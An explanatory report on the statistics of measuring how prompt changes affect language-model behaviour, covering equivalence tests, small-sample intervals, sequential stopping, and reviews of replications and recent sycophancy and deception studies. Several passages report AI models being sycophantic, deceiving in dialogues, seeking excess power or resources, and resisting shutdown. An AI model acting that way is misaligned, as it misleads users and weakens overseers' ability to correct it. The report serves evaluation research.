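The mathematics pilot took 2,560 requests, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to inform. Qiu therefore thinks a pilot is worthwhile only if several evaluations can use its results. The company could use its records of earlier prompt changes instead, although a new instruction's effect may vary more than those of earlier ones did.

### Testing for equivalence

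Suppose the company estimates that its sentence raises honesty by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.9. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 4.7 points. The result isn't significant, but it also isn't evidence that the sentence has no effect, because a gain of 4 points fits the data about as well as a loss of 2.

An *equivalence test* checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Before collecting data, the company decides that a change of less than 5 points in either direction wouldn't matter. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is −5 points or lower and that it is +5 points or higher. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it concludes that the effect lies between them. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end, fits inside the margin:

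| Standard error | Estimate | 90% interval | Inside ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 ($K = 5$) | 1 | −2.1 to 4.1 | Yes |
| 3.6 ($K = 1$) | 1 | −4.9 to 6.9 | No |

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but only the first supports a claim of equivalence. The study with $K = 1$ could never have supported one, because its 90% interval is always almost 12 points wide and the equivalence margin spans only 10. Even at $K = 5$, a sentence with no effect would pass the equivalence test only about 70% of the time, rising to about 81% at $K = 7$.

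The margin has to be chosen before the results are seen, because anyone who has seen an interval of −2.1 to 4.1 can choose a margin of 4.2 and claim no effect. It also has to suit the decision. With a margin of 5 points, a sentence that makes four more answers in every hundred dishonest could count as having no effect, which the company may find unacceptable. If the company only wants to rule out harm, it needs only the lower end of the interval, which rules out a fall of more than 2.1 points. In a large study, an effect can be both statistically significant and within the margin, for instance 2 points with a standard error of 0.5.

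### Calibrating the whole measurement

A claim of no effect is more convincing if the researcher has shown that the same procedure detects real effects and doesn't report false ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) develops a way to show this, based on how laboratories check their scales. Kaplan compared a language model with cheaper-to-run versions on 220 prompts. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 rating points beforehand. A version with its weights stored at lower precision scored 0.01 points higher than the original. The 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.12, was within the margin, and the version passed.

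Kaplan's later study of harmful medical advice adapted the procedure to changes in a model's behaviour. It tested fine-tuning, or further training on a set of examples, so the effects it found don't carry over to prompts, though most of the method does. The earlier study lists changed system prompts among the procedure's possible uses.

The first step is a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers that should differ only by chance. In the earlier study, every version of the model answered every question twice. On questions about whether the model seeks more resources or power than a task needs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, about as many as chance would produce. The company could run its control prompt twice, which would reveal a standard error that is too small. The earlier study also included a version that ran through the new software but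 was mathematically certain to behave like the original, which exposed two software defects. The company could likewise run its treatment software with the extra sentence left blank.

A null test can't reveal that a judge overrates long answers, because both sets of answers are equally long. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. A prompt that lengthens the answers can break that condition.

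The second step is to apply known doses. Kaplan trained versions of one model on 6,000 medical answers, with a fixed share of harmful answers in each version. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers about resources and power fell by 5 points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 15 when half were, 30 when three quarters were and 43 when all were. Prompts have no such natural scale. The company could test increasingly blunt instructions to be honest and check that the effects are in the right order, but it couldn't predict how large they should be. The same dose may also have a different effect in another study. In Kaplan's earlier study, two versions that had lost 0.59 and 1.05 rating points in previous runs lost 1.07 and 1.67 on the new prompts.

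Kaplan treated the 30 questions on resources and power, not their 180 paraphrases, as the independent units. Answers to paraphrases of the same question were correlated, which made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be with independent answers.

Kaplan then reported the smallest change the study could detect. It was about 3 points for the model with reasoning switched on, which gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for a second model and for the first with reasoning off. The AI scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so more questions would have lowered these minimums more than a better scorer would have.

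For results that weren't significant, Kaplan reported the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% interval. For the company's estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 1.9, that range would be ±4.1 points. Readers can compare this bound with whatever margin matters to them, which is useful when nobody set one in advance. Kaplan acknowledges having taken the measurements in the fine-tuning study before calculating the bounds and choosing 5 points as a reference.

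A bound holds only for the settings tested. With reasoning on, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers stayed within 3 points of the model trained on correct ones, although that bound doesn't account for differences of up to about 3 points between servers. With reasoning off, it was 30 points worse. If the company tests its sentence only with reasoning on, it can't claim equivalence for users who have reasoning off.

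In one side experiment, Kaplan tested a prompt that placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, as if the model had given those answers itself. Compared with 100 correct exchanges, they changed the share of acceptable answers on resources and power by less than 1 point, with a bound of ±2.5. But the model reached its token limit before answering 55 of 790 test questions, which never happened with the correct exchanges. The bound covers only finished answers, and the prompt clearly affected whether the model finished them.

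### Small samples and rare behaviours

Suppose the company writes 20 requests for help with forging a building inspection report, and the assistant refuses all of them. The usual standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/20} = 0$, so the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from 100% to 100%. A *bootstrap* interval, which is computed by repeatedly redrawing 20 results at random from the observed ones, also has zero width, because every redrawn set contains only refusals.

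Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using normal confidence intervals in large samples. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%, all equally likely, so it includes the extremes, where normal intervals work worst.

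For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*. The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ that is compatible with the observed rate $\hat p$ when the standard error comes from $p$ itself:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

For 20 refusals out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

Paired comparisons have the same weakness. If all 20 items score the same under both prompts, the normal interval for the difference has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows for correlation between the paired scores. In simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo found that an older method by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster. The method adds one improved item and one worsened item to the data before applying the usual formula. For 20 unchanged items, it gives an interval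 from −12.6 to 12.6 points.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method according to the type of score:

| Paired scores | Interval for the difference | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Bonett–Price | A version of McNemar's test |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | t interval on a log-odds scale | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Ratings such as 1 to 5 | Bayesian | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For paired scores of 0 or 1, none of the bootstrap methods tested reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo has not yet published a validation of the software's methods for repeated answers, so someone with 20 items and $K = 5$ answers to each has less guidance. With 200 dilemmas and honesty near 70%, the ordinary paired t interval works well.

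Measuring rare behaviours takes large samples, even with the right interval. If the assistant helps with none of 200 independent forgery requests, the Wilson interval for its rate of helping still extends to 1.9%. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version of a model.

Kaplan recommends questions on which the model's initial score isn't near either end of the scale, so that changes are easier to detect. The company could follow this advice by writing especially tempting requests, to which the assistant agrees 40% of the time. But if its sentence lowered that rate to 30%, the company still wouldn't know how much the sentence lowers the 0.9% rate in ordinary use.

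### Checking the results before the end

Suppose the company tests its 200 dilemmas in ten batches of 20, calculates a p-value after each batch and stops as soon as one is below 0.05. If the sentence has no effect, this produces a false positive about 19% of the time. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold, and the company stops before later data can correct the estimate. Adding more dilemmas because the first 200 gave $p = 0.06$ is a milder form of the same mistake.

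If the company plans its checks in advance, it can use a stricter threshold at each one. For ten equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.0106 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. This is less strict than Bonferroni's 0.005, because successive checks share most of their data.

A *confidence sequence* allows the results to be checked any number of times as they arrive. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed only at a sample size chosen beforehand. In a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that *any* of the successive intervals misses the true value is at most 5%. To construct one, we can imagine a gambler for every possible effect, who starts with 1 dollar and bets against that effect as each new result arrives. If that effect is the true one, the bets are fair or unfavourable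 to the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains all the effects whose gamblers have never reached 20 dollars.

A common type of confidence sequence is about 55% wider than an ordinary interval even at the sample size that suits it best, so it takes about 2.4 times as many dilemmas to reach the same precision. Researchers can offset some of this increase by choosing informative items. *CELEUS* (2026) does this and also uses predictions for untested items. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than other methods. But Hsu and Shekhar found that simple random selection sometimes beat their more elaborate rules. Both papers estimate one model's score, so the company would have to adapt the methods to estimate differences between prompts.

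*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops collecting answers once an estimate is precise enough, whether or not the result is significant. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten answers per item, it would have needed 57% to 97% fewer answers. The final scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

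Stopping at a target precision is safer than stopping at a significant result, but it can still go wrong with rare behaviours. If the first answers happen to contain no forgeries, the interval looks narrow and the test ends too soon. For rates below 1%, Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine tests had a rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

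The company can collect its 2,000 answers in an afternoon, so it has little to gain from stopping early and can fix the number in advance. Sequential methods are more useful when every answer requires a human rater or hours of work by an AI agent.

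## How prompt studies are done now

Most researchers who compare language models don't report how much their results could vary by chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new tests for language models. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results.

### What the audits count

The 445 papers come from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. GPT-4o mini screened 2,189 candidates by title and abstract, and 29 experts then read the remaining 522 and excluded 77. For each paper, one reviewer noted the statistical methods used to aggregate and compare scores, and a second reviewer sorted these notes into a short list of categories. The 16% includes papers that reported only uncertainty estimates, so the share with a suitable test is probably lower. Pairs of reviewers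 independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on 68% of the answers on average. Bean and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the question about statistics, so the 16% is approximate.

Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, reviewed 286 papers since 2022 from the three top software engineering conferences that used a generative language model to automate some task. Six coders answered 11 questions about each paper, after two practice rounds in which they compared their answers. In 44.06% of the papers, the researchers described different versions of a prompt and gave results for them. In 23.43%, they named prompting as a threat to the validity of their results.

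The 44% includes every paper that compared prompts, whether or not the comparison was sound. A paper qualified even if the researchers had run two prompts once each and printed both scores. The coders recorded whether a comparison existed, but not how many answers it used or whether anyone tested the difference. They also found that 46.5% of the papers mentioned refining at least some prompts. If those researchers refined a prompt on the same tasks they later reported, their scores are subject to the winner's curse. Only 16.43% of the papers named the exact version of the model, so most of the comparisons would be hard to repeat.

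Statistical inference may be becoming less common. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, report that the share of text-generation papers using it fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. They do not state how many papers they counted or what qualified as statistical inference, and they report no significance test for the decline. If they counted equal numbers of papers in both years, the 4.6-point fall would be statistically significant only with about 765 or more papers per year.

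The failure to test differences for statistical significance predates chatbots. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) covers 769 papers and records whether researchers tested the difference between two systems' automatic scores for significance. The share that did peaked at 65.0% in 2011.

Of the four audits, only the one by Korn and colleagues studied prompts. The other three cover comparisons between models, text-generation methods or translation systems, so their evidence about prompt studies is indirect. None of the four counts how many claims about prompts rest on several wordings, a placebo or a paired test. Adding the missing statistics can change a study's conclusions. When Długosz and colleagues added them to GSM-Symbolic, the reported drop was significant for only eight of 20 models.

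### Five prompting techniques, tested again

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce some of the best-known claims about prompts. They tested five techniques on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They picked 150 error-free tasks by hand from each of five reasoning tests, 750 in all, and set the temperature to 0.

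| Technique | Text added to the task | Average change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | 0% | 0.80 |
| Expert role | A description of a relevant expert | +1% | 0.21 |
| Educated user | A biography of a highly educated user | −1% | 0.20 |
| Uneducated user | A biography of a poorly educated user | −1% | 0.27 |
| Emotional appeal | For example, "This is very important to my career" | +1% | 0.74 |
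| Re-reading | The same task a second time | Significant gains for two of the six models | below 0.05 for those two |

The two user biographies test a single claim, that models give worse answers to people who seem unable to check them.

The emotional appeals come from a 2023 paper on a technique called EmotionPrompt, which reported a relative improvement of 115%. The researchers tried 11 appeals and emphasised the results of the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published scores over all the appeals, the relative improvement fell to 4.42% on BIG-Bench, the set of tasks behind the 115% figure, and to 2.58% across all the tests.

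The replication also has weaknesses. Its chi-squared values are consistent with an analysis that used one answer per task and prompt and treated the answers under the two prompts as independent. Both prompts were used on the same tasks, so this test loses the benefit of pairing. For instance, Llama 3-70B solved 13 more of the 150 CommonsenseQA tasks with the step-by-step instruction, and the unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.14. McNemar's test, which is paired, would have given a p-value below 0.05 if the result had changed on 37 tasks or fewer, which is quite possible for one model at temperature 0.

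That wouldn't have proved the instruction works, since this was the largest gain among 30 combinations of model and test. The same applies to the largest loss. Llama 3-70B did 11.33 points worse on StrategyQA with the instruction, with a p-value of about 0.03, but 30 tests produce one or two results like that by chance. The gains from re-reading are more convincing, with p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.00001, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for all six prompts and six models.

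Vaugrante and colleagues also treat non-significant results as failed replications. This is reasonable for the instruction to reason step by step, because the original study of it reported an average improvement of about 36%. With 4,500 answers under each prompt, the replication's average has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a gain that large would have been obvious.

For re-reading, the result on Claude 3 Opus neither confirms nor contradicts the original claim. The original study found an average gain of only 2.7% on OpenAI's models. If a model solves about 80% of the 750 tasks, an unpaired test has 80% power only if the true gain is almost 6 points or more. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points, with an unpaired 95% interval from about −1 to 5, which includes both zero and the original gain.

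The control condition had also changed. The early models in the step-by-step studies often gave only an answer unless asked for reasoning. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the instruction and 931 with it, so the control answers already contained some reasoning. Vaugrante and colleagues consider it likely that the instruction worked on the older models and has since become redundant.

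They made several good choices that are still uncommon. They checked the tasks and the scoring by hand, published the dates of their experiments, and randomly chose one of the emotional appeals for each task. Because of this random choice, their estimate averages over wordings, while the original headline result came from the best wording.

Meincke and colleagues retested two of these techniques in later Wharton School reports, again collecting many answers to each question. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning modestly improved average performance in models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer. *Playing Pretend* (2025) found that expert personas gave no consistent benefit on difficult multiple-choice questions, and that personas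 with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. These results mostly agree with the replication, and the repeated answers make them better evidence. They concern accuracy on questions with known answers, so they don't settle whether a persona or an instruction can change a model's honesty.

### Recent studies of sycophancy and deception

Many newer studies test whether prompts change a model's conduct. A common subject is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The seven studies in the table below date from 2025 and 2026, and each compares how different prompts affect sycophancy, deception or a related tendency. They illustrate different designs but aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is.

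Four of these studies concern sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) tests an instruction to judge independently, among other prompts. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, varies how users phrase their opinions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines whether an instruction about answer format affects measured sycophancy, and *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) checks its findings under three descriptions of the situation.

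*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) covers deception in conversations such as negotiations. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had AI models reanalyse data from published studies and tested whether asking for support or for scepticism changed the results. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), Teo, Jain and colleagues measured how often a model interrupts a student who is solving a problem.

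| Study | Prompts compared | Control | Items, repeats and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SyPS* | Requests for reassurance, emotional pressure, an instruction to judge independently | Neutral prompt | Difference calculated for each item |
| Dubois and colleagues | Questions and statements; two remedies for sycophancy | Each remedy serves as a comparison for the other | Factorial design |
| *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | Format instruction in the question or in the user's objection | No format instruction | Equivalence test with a margin set in advance |
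| *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | Casual friend, expert | Neutral prompt without a persona | Same items, 10 answers per item and stance |
| *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* | Instruction to deceive, instruction to put the task first | No instruction | Several models, each under every prompt |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Request for support, request for scepticism | Neutral instructions | 180 published studies, 5 runs each |
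| Teo and colleagues | Request to intervene only if necessary | Standard instructions | 1,500 problems, 3 runs each in the main experiment |

### Which conclusions are at risk

*SyPS* defines the effect of its anti-sycophancy instruction as an item's score under that instruction minus its score under the neutral prompt. This is enough for an operator who only wants to know what adding the instruction does. But without a placebo, the comparison can't show that the idea of independent judgement causes the effect. In İşcan's experiment on code repair, for instance, a placebo did at least as well as the real error messages.

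Dubois and colleagues come closer to isolating a cause. They used a factorial design to vary how certain users sounded, whether they spoke in the first person, and whether they affirmed or denied something. They found much more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and more still when the statements sounded more certain. They also found that turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than simply instructing the model not to be sycophantic.

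The plain instruction is a demanding control because it also aims to reduce sycophancy. If both remedies worked only by making the model more careful in general, neither should have done much better than the other. But the result depends on how well the researchers wrote the instruction. To claim that rewriting beats instructions in general, they would need to test it against several wordings. *AfriSyCo* includes wording as a factor in its design for this reason.

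The expert prompt in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* gives the model the role of an expert, asks for an honest assessment and attributes the statement to "a user". The neutral prompt does none of this. If agreement fell under the expert prompt, no one could tell which change was responsible. Three quite different prompts do suit the study's more modest purpose of checking whether its main findings depend on the original "casual friend" scenario. The study also examines *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The researchers halved the steering strength under the new prompts to keep the answers coherent, so a weaker effect there could come from the lower strength, the prompt or both.

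*Are You Sure You're Sure?* shows how an unnoticed instruction can distort a test of how often a model gives in when a user objects to its answer. In one such test, SycEval, every objection to a free-form response includes a demand for a concise answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave in 80.1% of the time under the most restrictive format instruction and 59.5% of the time with no format instruction. Moving the instruction from the objection to the original question reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 54.7% to 42.8%.

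If the company used such a template to test its sentence about everyone concerned, it would measure the sentence's effect on a model with little room to defend its answer, and its users would get a different effect. Comparing the same items under both prompts wouldn't help, because the template demands concise answers under both.

In the same study, the researchers are careful about results near zero. Moving the instruction had no significant effect on Qwen3-4B's free-form answers, and an equivalence test confirmed that any effect was within a margin set beforehand. Two results on multiple-choice questions were also not significant, but the researchers don't claim that those effects are absent.

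Other studies are less strict about this. Holtdirk and colleagues describe the differences between their requests for support and for scepticism as small. The share of studies in which the AI analysis came close to the original effect size differed by 4 percentage points between the two requests. But the main analysis had usable results for only 169 studies. If the request changed whether the AI analysis came close in a fifth of them, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 11 points.

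Their outcome measure could also miss an effect. An analysis counted as close if its estimate was within 0.05 of the original on a standard scale, in either direction. A request for supportive evidence might push some estimates up towards the original and others up past it, and the share of close results could stay the same. To test for this bias, we would compare the estimates themselves and check which way they moved.

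Holtdirk and colleagues handled another comparison more thoroughly. They gave the models the full paper, the paper without its methods section, or only the abstract. They averaged the effect sizes over five runs, used tests for repeated measurements on the same studies, and applied a Bonferroni correction to the pairwise comparisons. The share of close results was 24%, 24% and 22% respectively. Their paper reports these rates and the method along with the finding that none of the differences was significant.

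Teo and colleagues summarise their test of a prompt in a footnote. In the main experiment, models interrupted the student in 90% of cases, often when the student would have reached the right answer alone. Several variations, including an instruction to intervene only when truly necessary, gave "qualitatively similar results", with details in an appendix. This supports the main claim that models interrupt too much, but it doesn't estimate the instruction's effect. If the instruction had lowered the rate from 90% to 75%, the results would still look qualitatively similar, but the 15-point difference would matter to a school choosing a system prompt.

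### Outcomes that depend on the prompt

Some studies analyse only part of the answers, and the prompt may affect which answers are included. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which one informed model can warn the other players about a deadly room or deceive them. Its prompt variations use the same design as the baseline, so the conditions are easy to compare. Among runs in which the informed model was honest, the share in which another player still entered the room fell from 88% in the baseline to 0.4% (one of 229 runs).

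A fall this large is hard to explain away, but smaller differences would need more caution because the prompt can change which runs are honest. Suppose a prompt makes the informed model honest in difficult situations where it used to lie. The honest runs would then include more of the difficult situations than before, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The safest analysis counts all the runs under each prompt, including the dishonest ones.

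The game also shows that greater honesty doesn't guarantee a better result for the people or models who depend on it. After honesty training, the informed model was honest in 94% of runs, but another player still entered the room in 22% of runs. The model's warnings were short, and 37% of the other players voiced scepticism. Steering the model towards honesty produced longer warnings, and only 4% of the other players were sceptical. Both methods changed the model itself, so these figures don't measure the effects of prompts. But a prompt that changes the length of an answer could create the same gap between an honesty score and its consequences.

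*Think Before You Lie* (2026) scores whether a model *recommends* deception in a dilemma. It found that models recommend honesty more often when they reason before answering, and that the effect grows with the length of the reasoning. Recommendations are easy to score, and scoring them doesn't require deciding whether a model can intend to deceive. They are the right measure for the company's dilemma about the employee's reference, where what matters is the advice to the manager. A claim about whether the assistant lies to its own users would also need evidence that models that recommend deception more often lie to users more often.

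Scoring is harder in some studies than in others. Teo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare the student's answers with a reference solution, which is easier than judging honesty. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models giving help, but it scored the student's answers, not its own messages, so a preference for its own writing was unlikely to affect the results. Holtdirk and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by comparing numbers that the models had computed from data.

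In the study on deceptive dialogue, the researchers told models to deceive as a positive control, and the deception scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose by more than 0.6. This shows that the models can deceive on request, but not how often they do so unprompted. An instruction to put the task first could also increase deception when the task's goals were ambiguous. That result is more informative about ordinary use, since a business might write a similar instruction without thinking of deception.

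AI companies also study such prompts and training methods, sometimes on unusual models. In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation of techniques for eliciting honesty, using a varied collection of models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. Such models are useful because researchers know what dishonest behaviour to look for. However, the results measure effects in those models, and a prompt that makes them more honest may do little for an assistant that is already honest in 70% of dilemmas. Google DeepMind analysed shutdown resistance in an ordinary model, which gives more direct evidence about the model people use but covers only one environment.

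### Reporting guidelines and software

Most guidelines focus on disclosure. Korn and colleagues asked 105 members of the committees that select papers for software engineering conferences what they expect researchers to report about prompts, and sorted the answers into essential, desirable and exceptional elements. Expectations and practice differed most on the exact model version, the reasons for a prompt's design, and prompting as a threat to validity. In an earlier guideline, Baltes and colleagues made eight recommendations about prompts, including publishing the full text, explaining its design and sharing logs.

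Baltes and colleagues' recommendations make an experiment easier to repeat. But a company could follow all of them, publish its two system prompts in full, and still have tested only one wording, without a placebo prompt.

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that covers more of the statistics. They ask researchers to justify their sample size, give uncertainty estimates for all main scores, check whether format requirements affect performance and validate any automatic reading of the answers. They also recommend testing different phrasings of the same question. The checklist is for people who build tests to compare models, so it doesn't include a control prompt. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend averaging results, documenting the experiment and reporting p-values. Following that advice would have prevented the 115% headline, but not the unpaired tests in their own replication.

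Guidance from government bodies is less specific. According to Arawjo, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST have proposed using confidence intervals and measures against errors by AI judges. Their proposals don't explain which methods to use with fewer than 100 items, or how to include a judge's errors in the interval. Prediction-powered inference, the best-known correction for these errors, is still obscure in some fields. Arawjo found only 10 results for the term in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery.

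Software can fill part of this gap. Arawjo notes that two popular commercial prompt-testing tools, Weave and promptfoo, showed no uncertainty at the time of writing. Arawjo's evalstats takes a spreadsheet in which each row lists an item, a condition and a score, plus the run if there are repeats. It gives intervals for the differences between conditions and marks conditions that are statistically tied. This makes a paired analysis about as easy as calculating two averages.

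The package deals only with results already collected. Arawjo leaves the choice of items, the validity of the outcome and the design of prompts and judges to other work. If the company entered its control prompt and eight wordings as nine conditions, it would get 36 comparisons between individual prompts, but it wants to know the average effect of the instruction. The program also can't check whether the prompt labelled "control" was a fair comparison. It would calculate an equally narrow interval for a placebo that accidentally left out the task, the mistake İşcan caught in a pilot run.
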